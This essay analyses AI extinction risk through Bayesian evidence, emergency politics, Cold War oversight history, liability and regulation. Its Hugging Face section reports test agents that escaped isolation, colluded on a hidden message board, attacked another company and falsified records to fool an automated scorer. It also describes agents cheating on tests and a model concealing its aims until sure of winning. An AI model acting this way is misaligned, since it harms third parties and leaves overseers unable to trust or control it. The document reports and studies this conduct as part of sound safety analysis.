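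One answer is that an unpopular view can still be true. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but argue that when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to stake everyone's future on one that few people share. They also accept that almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, which limits their objection. It is strong against a measure that passes a cost-benefit test only when 10^16 people are added, but weak against one that passes for the 8 billion people now alive. A legislature could therefore ask a developer or an agency to justify an extraordinary power by the lives of living people alone, and be much more suspicious if it could not.

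Longtermists can also answer that voters are biased, because the people with most to lose from extinction do not exist yet and cannot vote. Cremer and Kemp respond that citizens tend to be more cautious than their governments, citing low public support for using nuclear weapons and citizens' assemblies that recommended sweeping climate policies. This evidence shows that voters want to avoid disasters that might hit them or their children, but not that they would give any weight to people living a million years from now. The two sides therefore still disagree about whether leaving those people out is a mistake.

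Parts of Cremer and Kemp's critique are out of date. They complained that the field treated progress as inevitable and hardly ever asked how to stop dangerous technologies, but by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for slower progress in AI. Their question about who decides has become more pressing. A company that builds a technology its own staff think might kill everyone risks the lives of people it never asked, which is more serious than a philosopher writing a bad paper that gives 10^16 future people too much weight.

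### Why quiet years prove little

Nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards, so the evidence has to come from years without one, and those years provide very little.

A few years without extinction are only weak evidence against a warning of high risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to show this. Suppose someone starts out thinking two hypotheses equally likely: that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction each year, and that it has a 0.1% chance. The probability of five years without extinction is 0.9^5, or about 59%, under the first hypothesis and 0.999^5, or about 99.5%, under the second. After five such years, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis is therefore 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.995), or about 37%. Getting it below 5% would take 29 years without extinction, and if the high-risk hypothesis were true, humanity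 would have only about a one in twenty chance of surviving that long.

Hubinger's figure works out at roughly 1% a year. At that rate instead of 10%, five quiet years lower the probability of the high-risk hypothesis only from 50% to 49%. Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence at all, since nobody could have observed the alternative.

Precautions also make a warning harder to test. Suppose that AI would carry a 10% yearly risk if nobody did anything, but that developers' safeguards reduce it to 0.1%. Years without a catastrophe are then exactly as likely as if AI had carried a 0.1% risk without any safeguards, so even a thousand such years would not change the odds that AI is dangerous without them.

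For reasons like these, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) concluded after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI that nobody can prove or disprove that such a catastrophe will happen, only judge how plausible it is. They also found many bold claims with little support. Their conclusion seems right about extinction itself, but most accounts of how AI might cause extinction also imply that certain things would happen first, and people would still be here to see whether they did.

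Suppose a particular warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing in any year under the high-risk hypothesis and a 10% chance under the low-risk hypothesis. If a year passes without the sign, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis falls from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. One year without the sign is stronger evidence against high risk than five years without a catastrophe. If the sign appears, the probability rises from 50% to about 86%.

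How many signs to expect beforehand depends on how the catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Anyone who expects the accumulative kind should expect to see damage mount, and should lose confidence if it doesn't. A decisive catastrophe might give little notice. In the extreme case, an AI system that concealed its aims until it was sure of winning would produce no signs at all, so outsiders would have no way to check the warning in advance.

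The method works only if people name the sign and agree on both probabilities beforehand. Otherwise each side can decide afterwards that it had expected the event all along.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The closest thing to a warning sign so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents, programs in which a model works on a task for hours or days without supervision. To see the models' full ability, it switched off safeguards that its products normally have. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but from 8 July many of them got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

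Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day it connected the activity with the intrusion, and on 21 July it went public. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised that the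 attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help the group. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own exercises so that others could learn something.

The outsiders also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them, and they were mainly trying to learn how to fool it. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

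OpenAI attributed the behaviour to a rare combination of some impossible exercises, unusually persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their own tasks. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also contributed, because some models had earned rewards for undetected cheating, which made further cheating more likely. The rate of cheating rose over the training runs that led to the incident.

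OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and by the end of that month some had reached the internet when they should not have. In late June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the system they were using to communicate. After making repairs, it restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents found a new way out within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that some could have prompted an earlier response.

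The investigation left important gaps. The seven questions OpenAI agreed with the researchers omitted whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether similar incidents had happened before. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the researchers wrote that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, to analyse it. Copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be sure it had analysed the evidence honestly.

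### Near miss or bad engineering

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The other is that AI is speeding up its own development. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he thinks the industry came close to something much worse, because more capable agents with the same dispositions could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argues that the problem is not confined to OpenAI, since milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

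An essay in Breakthrough Journal gives a more mundane explanation. Its two authors claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent years arguing against apocalyptic claims in environmental politics. They think OpenAI rewarded its models for cheating, gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, turned off the safeguards, and ran the models in a badly secured test environment. In their view, the models then behaved as they had been trained to. They compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in publicly released models with reasonable safeguards, and they think people debating AI are so preoccupied with extinction that they neglect the harm people could do with it.

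The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that the engineering was poor. Their agreement about the engineering does not settle the dispute, because poor engineering also causes many near misses in aviation. They disagree about whether better engineering will keep working as the models improve. The failed repair in July supports Amodei's position. OpenAI knew that agents had broken its controls, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and lost control again almost immediately. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

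A weak point in Amodei's extrapolation is his assumption that agents willing to attack a company to pass a test would also do something catastrophic if they could. Whether they would go further is one of the questions the investigators had to leave out. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The harm Amodei predicts, a hijacking of the internet, is also catastrophic rather than existential. People could recover from it, and extinction would require a further chain of events.

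Researchers can test some links in that chain through argument, without waiting for an extinction to happen. An essay in Breakthrough Journal discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. RAND excluded nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads to kill everyone, but it found that secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases was a plausible route. The essay makes the good objection that an AI able to secretly take over so much industry could also make more warheads.

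With the earlier figures of 60% and 10%, the incident would raise the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50% to 86%. The sceptics would reject the 10%. If they thought that models trained and tested so carelessly had a 50% chance of producing such an incident even if the high-risk hypothesis were false, the probability would rise only to 55%. No one had settled these numbers before July, so the incident cannot show which reading is right. The two readings do imply different things about what happens next, though neither side listed them.

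| What to watch | If it was a near miss | If it was bad engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models in secure tests with solvable tasks | Agents still cooperate to evade controls, and get better at it | The behaviour largely disappears |
| Other developers | Similar incidents, even at careful companies | Incidents only where training rewards cheating or tests are badly secured |
| Products in public use | Failures start to get past the normal safeguards | Failures stay rare, and most harm comes from human misuse |
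| Agents' abilities by September 2027 | Enough to seize and hold a very large botnet | Dangerous mainly in the hands of human attackers |

The evidence on public products so far favours the sceptics. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems around it. It found that adding the instructions and software used with its models in ChatGPT could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer. However, OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the remaining attempts would still matter for a system with hundreds of millions of users.

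Amodei's prediction is easier to test because it has a date, but following his own remedy could make the result ambiguous. If developers slow down and no giant botnet appears by September 2027, he can credit the slowdown, while his critics can say he was wrong. Testing the agents in a sealed copy of the internet would avoid this problem by showing what they can and will do, whether or not anything happens outside. But it would require much more access than OpenAI has given. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. The three researchers at OpenAI could not run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

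## Emergency politics and earlier institutions built around catastrophic danger

Governments and voters have to decide how to treat a warning of extinction without waiting for proof. They can handle the danger like other public problems, through debates, budgets and lawsuits, or they can set some of the normal rules aside. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied how societies make that choice, mostly in connection with war, terrorism and migration.

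### How an issue becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of what they called securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, usually a state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures against the threat, such as war or detention without trial. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves normal politics.

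The size of a danger doesn't decide whether a society accepts emergency measures against it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Societies tolerate the accidents, but since September 2001 they have accepted mass surveillance and long wars to stop terrorism. The theory is about how people are persuaded that there is an emergency, so it applies to justified emergencies as well as invented ones.

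The audience can also reject the claim. Until it accepts, the speaker has only made what Buzan and his colleagues call a securitizing move. They said little about who the audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed, and *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, describes this gap at length. The review suggests looking for the "enabling audience", meaning whoever can authorise the measure. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public, but he got the approval he needed when Parliament voted for the war.

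The one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in May 2023 shows how the steps apply to AI. The speakers were executives and hundreds of researchers, the threat was extinction, and the thing to be saved was humanity. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts about AI and classed the statement as an attempt to securitize AI on behalf of humanity. They think it went beyond ordinary risk management because it put AI beside nuclear war. That seems to overstate what the statement did, since the signatories asked only for "a global priority" and named no exceptional measure.

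The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met industry leaders to discuss existential risk the week before the statement (Hobson and Corry, *Existential security*, 2023), but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the whole debate. According to New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, though the arrival of ChatGPT may explain as much of the rise as the statement does. Hardly anyone protested. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes without passing a law, but the institutes could only make recommendations, and the EU adopted its AI Act through the usual votes.

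The warning drew attention and led to some new offices, but nobody got emergency powers. This is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction is enough to exempt an institution from the rules. The evidence is weak, though, because the signatories had asked for so little that there was hardly anything to refuse.

Officials can also treat AI as a security matter without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. About 20% of the passages they coded in the order were about regulation and under 2% were about militarisation. In the commission's report, which mentioned China 696 times, the figures were 3% and 11%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because it leads to precautions that fit into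 normal politics, such as the reporting duties that drug makers and airlines already have.

Hobson and Corry are less reassured. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk can be distant and uncertain, and some risk always remains. Precautions against risk can therefore spread further than emergency measures against an enemy, and it may never be clear when to end them.

### Who decides that there is an emergency

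The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that legislators write laws for normal conditions and cannot list every danger that might destroy the state. Somebody therefore has to decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and no rule can settle that decision beforehand. If Schmitt was right, legal limits on emergency power stop working in a serious emergency.

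The history of the Weimar Republic seemed to support Schmitt. Article 48 of its constitution let the president suspend basic rights but required him to withdraw his measures if parliament demanded it. Parliament did so in July 1930, but President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decrees. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, he used the same article to suspend civil liberties, which Hitler never restored. Schmitt joined the Nazi party that spring.

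Defenders of constitutional limits reply that Weimar's were badly designed, because the president who declared an emergency could dissolve the parliament that reviewed it. Other constitutions separate these powers. In the Roman Republic, a consul appointed the dictator, who served for at most six months, until Sulla and Caesar ignored the limit. In 1952, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and he returned them when the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and the National Assembly voted it down within three hours, while soldiers were in the building.

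These cases show that rules can bind the decision. Schmitt would have replied that the rules depend on soldiers obeying them, and the Korean vote did take effect because the army obeyed it.

A company can decide alone that a danger justifies breaking a normal rule, though it can't suspend anyone's civil liberties. Anthropic made a small decision of this kind when it secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people building frontier models, although nobody outside the company had agreed that there was an emergency.

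### Speaking for humanity

Hobson and Corry put Schmitt's question to the people who study existential risk. Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field. They were responding to Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who had proposed existential security, a policy framework that would protect humankind as national security protects states.

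Hobson and Corry object that humanity has no government to speak for it. Anyone who claims to speak for humanity also gets to decide who belongs to it and what its safety requires, and powerful states have justified a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Hobson and Corry fear that in practice a "global security elite" would pursue existential security through the existing international hierarchy. They describe this as a danger but give no case where it has happened, and they credit Sears with asking what security should look like when a catastrophe would cross every border.

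Sears's own historical research points to a different problem, which is that appeals to humanity's safety usually fail. According to the abstract of his dissertation, which appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, a pattern he called macrosecuritization failure. Because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree, and when they are rivals, their leaders fear one another more than the shared danger. He studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI.

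The clearest case is atomic energy. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* (2025) opens with a speech from June 1946 in which Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Seven weeks after the speech, while the talks continued, Truman signed a law that put American atomic energy under a national commission.

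Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how the bomb became permanent. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, argues that people at first disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the weapon. The yearly chance of nuclear war also seemed low enough for each government to leave the problem to the next. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, likewise find that policy makers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as permanent.

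The tendency Sears found has exceptions. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies his work to AI, lists ten cases he examined and counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes. National security sometimes helps, too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons for national reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards. Even this success was incomplete, because the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

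The essay criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. A word count is weak evidence, but Anthropic made a similar appeal to national security in June 2026, when it told Wired that its restriction on Fable was meant to hold back foreign adversaries. If Sears is right, a warning about extinction is most likely to produce real power when someone recasts it as a warning about a rival country. National agencies are therefore the best historical tests of whether anyone can correct such power.

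### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American bomb programme in January 1947, under a law Truman had signed the year before. The law made information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1954 Congress also told the commission to promote private nuclear power and regulate its safety.

The Atomic Energy Commission soon used the secrecy that protected the bomb to protect itself as well. In April 1947 a colonel working for the commission ordered staff to classify any document about experiments on people that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors in the bomb programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and most never learned what they had received. The public did not learn many of the patients' names until the Albuquerque Tribune published them in 1993.

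From 1951 the commission tested about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada and assured people downwind that they were safe. More than 4,000 sheep died downwind in the spring of 1953. The commission blamed poor feeding, although some of its own investigators suspected radiation. The ranchers sued and lost. The files became public only at the end of the 1970s, when reporters, Utah officials and a House subcommittee sought them. In 1990 Congress apologised to the people downwind and offered money to those with certain cancers.

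The commission had to correct itself much faster after the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb turned out to be more than twice as powerful as expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, said the boat must have been inside the danger zone, which was false. But the crew had sailed home with ash still on board, so Japanese doctors and scientists could examine the men and the ash. In February 1955 the commission admitted that fallout from such a bomb could threaten lives across about 7,000 square miles. The correction came faster partly because radiation sickness is far easier to recognise than a cancer that appears years later, and partly because the commission didn't hold most of the evidence in Japan, as it had in Nevada.

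The Atomic Energy Commission's double role as promoter and regulator lasted longer. In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Scientists reworked the estimate for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965 and got about 45,000 deaths. The commission did not release that study until 1973, when critics demanded it under the Freedom of Information Act.

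Congress should have been well placed to notice problems at the Atomic Energy Commission, because the law required the commission to keep a joint committee of both houses fully informed. The committee saw more than any outsider, but its leaders shared the commission's desire for nuclear power to grow and rarely used what they knew against it. Much of the pressure on the commission came from elsewhere. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the commission's own Livermore laboratory, calculated that the permitted radiation dose would cause thousands of extra cancers a year if everyone received it. The commission disputed this, and Tamplin lost most of his staff, but in 1971 the commission proposed far stricter limits on what reactors could release. That same year, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's environmental rules made "a mockery" of the law. At hearings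 in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the commission's laboratories testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling systems.

Congress abolished the commission in October 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The conflict of interest was notorious by then, but the oil crisis also played a part, because the government wanted a single agency to develop every kind of energy. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

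### The intelligence agencies and the Church Committee

In 1954 a secret report to President Eisenhower, by a panel under General James Doolittle, warned of an enemy bent on world domination and added that "there are no rules in such a game". The report contains nearly every step of securitization, including a threat to survival and a call for exceptional measures. But its audience was the president and a few officials, so the public had no chance to refuse those measures.

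The agencies were already acting in this spirit. The National Security Agency and its predecessor received copies of most telegrams leaving the United States. The CIA opened more than 200,000 letters. The FBI ran a covert campaign, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion that he kill himself.

Outsiders were the first to expose the FBI. In March 1971 a group of activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files to newspapers. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO the next month. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the New York Times that the CIA had violated its founding law by spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 for an inquiry led by Senator Frank Church.

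The Church Committee had its own staff, could subpoena documents, and interviewed about 800 people. It could also publish its findings, and in November 1975 it released its report on CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders even though President Ford had asked in writing that it be kept secret. Ford banned political assassination in 1976, both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law created a special court to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents inside the country.

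Some of this later eroded. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency bypass the new court. The New York Times reported this in December 2005, having held the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2008 Congress made much of the programme legal. The court itself secretly approved the collection of nearly all Americans' telephone records in 2006, and the public learned of it only in 2013, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents. Senators on the intelligence committee had known for years, and two had hinted at it in public, but secrecy rules kept them from telling voters about it.

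### How long correction took

| Error | Lasted | Exposed by | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assurances about the Bravo fallout | 1954–55, under a year | Japanese doctors and scientists | Publicity and diplomatic pressure |
| Unpublished accident study | 1965–73, 8 years | Critics of nuclear power | Freedom of information law |
| Bulk telephone records | 2001–15, 14 years | Snowden | An appeals court and Congress |
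| FBI campaign against political groups | 1956–71, 15 years | Burglars and reporters | Publicity, then the Senate inquiry |
| Promoter and regulator in one agency | 1954–74, 20 years | Staff scientists and outside critics | Courts and Congress |
| CIA letter opening | 1953–73, 20 years | Hersh, then official inquiries | The chief postal inspector, who threatened to stop cooperating |
| Copying of telegrams | 1945–75, 30 years | Congressional investigators | The defence secretary, as the inquiry began |
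| Denial of harm from Nevada fallout | 1953–90, 37 years | Reporters, Utah officials and a House subcommittee | Congress |

Institutions like these can be corrected. Courts and Congress stopped some of these practices outright, and Congress abolished one of the agencies. But most of the errors lasted more than a decade, and the true record is probably worse, because this list can include only errors that somebody found.

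In every row, someone got information that the agency didn't control or could no longer keep to itself. Access alone was not enough. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had access but shared the commission's aims, and the senators who knew about the telephone records could not publish what they knew. The Church Committee did better because it was also independent and free to report. A good deal of the exposure also depended on luck and on lawbreaking such as burglary, which oversight systems do not plan for.

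Nearly all of these errors concerned how the agencies behaved. An error about the danger itself is a harder test of accountability, because critics of existential-risk institutions argue that nobody can refute the institutions' central belief in time. In the late 1950s many American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The photographs gave them evidence independent of the Air Force, which had made the highest estimates and wanted more missiles of its own. This kind of correction works for claims about present AI systems but much less well for forecasts, because nobody can observe a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

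### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

Congress could abolish the Atomic Energy Commission because it had created and funded the agency. An AI developer belongs to its shareholders, earns its own revenue and could move some of its work abroad. A legislature can regulate such a company or demand its documents, but it doesn't control the company's budget.

In other ways a company is easier to correct. Families downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued over their cancers and lost because the government was immune, but a private developer has no such general protection. Engineers who talked about bomb designs risked prison, while an AI researcher who resigns and criticises the company mostly risks being sued or losing shares. Anyone can test a model on public sale, as Japanese scientists could test the ash, but not one that a company keeps for its own staff.

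The timescale is the most worrying difference. Amodei thinks rogue agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Of the eight errors in the table, only the one about Bravo ended that quickly. The agencies' mistakes injured and killed people, but the country could still hold hearings about them decades later.

Finally, people could not leave the commission or the intelligence agencies for a competitor. A rancher in Utah could not choose a different agency to test the bombs, nor could an American whose letters the CIA had opened choose a different intelligence service. AI developers, by contrast, have rivals that copy their products, hire their staff and compete for the same customers.

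## Competition as a check

Competition corrects some of an AI developer's mistakes quickly. If Claude gets worse or too expensive, customers can switch to ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, and Anthropic loses revenue. Buyers can also catch false claims about anything they can measure. Anthropic advertised its Claude Max subscriptions, which cost $100 and $200 a month, as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than a cheaper plan. Two subscribers sued because the weekly limits did not rise in the same proportion. A federal judge let their main claims proceed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, although Anthropic argued that reasonable customers would take the figures to mean usage per session.

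Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the same pressure will make AI models safe. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when the product endangers the person who buys it. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company, OpenAI's customers lost nothing and had no reason to cancel their subscriptions. A criminal who wants help with hacking may even prefer the more dangerous model.

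Competition is also bad at punishing carelessness about rare disasters. A developer that ignores a 1% yearly risk has about an even chance of going 69 years without the disaster. In the meantime, it has lower costs than its more careful rivals and a record that looks just as good.

### The liability gap

Courts can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, which gives its owners a reason to care about strangers. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, about what investors thought Anthropic was worth in June 2026, and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster for which it would be fully liable. Its owners' expected loss from that liability is at most $10 billion, however much harm the disaster would do.

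| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Owners' expected loss | Share the owners bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

Liability works well until the harm exceeds the value of the company. After that, the owners' expected loss stays at $10 billion however bad the disaster gets. A safeguard that cost $20 billion and halved the chance of the $100 trillion disaster would reduce the world's expected loss by $500 billion but the owners' by only $5 billion, so the owners would be $15 billion better off without the safeguard. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem".

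US law limited the nuclear industry's liability to far less than the damage an accident could cause. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that an accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, and in the same year Congress capped compensation for any one accident at $560 million. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the risk, and without the cap few companies would have built reactors. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between liability and potential damage for AI developers, but neither they nor their insurers could pay $100 trillion.

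Competition makes the safeguard even harder to buy. A developer that spends the $20 billion has to charge more or release its next model later, and customers notice the higher price or the delay but not the lower risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

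The people who run these companies would die in an extinction too, so they have more at stake than their shares. That gives them a real incentive to be careful, but competition weakens it. An executive who holds back removes only his own company's part of the danger, and if he thinks his rivals are more reckless, he may conclude that he is safer staying ahead of them.

A monopoly would have a smaller liability gap. A single developer worth $10 trillion would bear 10% of the expected harm in the last row instead of 1%, and it would be freer to wait. But customers would pay more and have nowhere to go if the product got worse, and with only one developer, the people who left OpenAI for Anthropic would have had to leave the field. Still, competition alone could never have controlled the risk of extinction, because most of the people who would suffer are not customers and the company can't pay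 for the damage.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

If competition can't control the risk, the obvious alternative is regulation. Critics worry that established companies will use regulation to get rid of competitors. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this worry in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation usually "is acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit. He reasoned that a rule's benefits go to a few companies, each of which gains enough to pay for lobbyists, while millions of voters share the costs and each loses too little to take notice. Apart from cash, the most valuable thing a government can give an industry is often control over who may enter it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation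 in 1938.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made the same charge about AI in September 2026. He said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called Anthropic's proposals the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules.

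This can happen without companies intending it, because many compliance costs are fixed. If audits, tests and lawyers cost $30 million a year, that is 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $30 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $60 million.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. A Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026 covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and kept its heaviest duties for those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Amodei has also argued for sparing companies that are not at the frontier, as Lawfare noted. A computing threshold resolves most of the complaint about start-ups. It does less for a well-funded laboratory about to catch up, which is the competitor incumbents have most reason to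 fear. Such a laboratory crosses the threshold just as it becomes a serious rival, before it has much revenue to pay for compliance. The Utah bill's revenue test would have helped by sparing it the heaviest duties until its yearly revenue reached $500 million.

Thresholds also leave gaps. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California safety bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Distillation makes this more likely, since it can transfer some of a large model's abilities to one that takes far less computing to train.

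### The open-model objection

Size thresholds do not help developers of large open models. These developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. Some safety rules assume that the developer stays in control after release, and might require it to watch for misuse, block dangerous users or withdraw the model. A company that sells access through its own servers can do all of this, but a company that has published its weights cannot. The California bill had this problem until legislators limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled.

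Supporters of open models also consider them a better check on powerful developers than any regulator. Customers can switch to them when prices rise, and independent researchers can inspect them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and many others signed a statement organised by Mozilla that called it naive to think tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. It judged the danger by what an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and a search engine.

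That reasoning still seems right, but the agency was judging the models of 2024, before any model could do the expert-level hacking that the AI Security Institute measured in Mythos. The main argument against open release is that if a published model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall the copies, and users can train away its safeguards. This is a serious defect by the standard of correction, though putting the same model in the hands of one company creates a different one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed about open release all year. Both have commercial interests in it, since open models undercut Anthropic's prices and run on Nvidia's chips.

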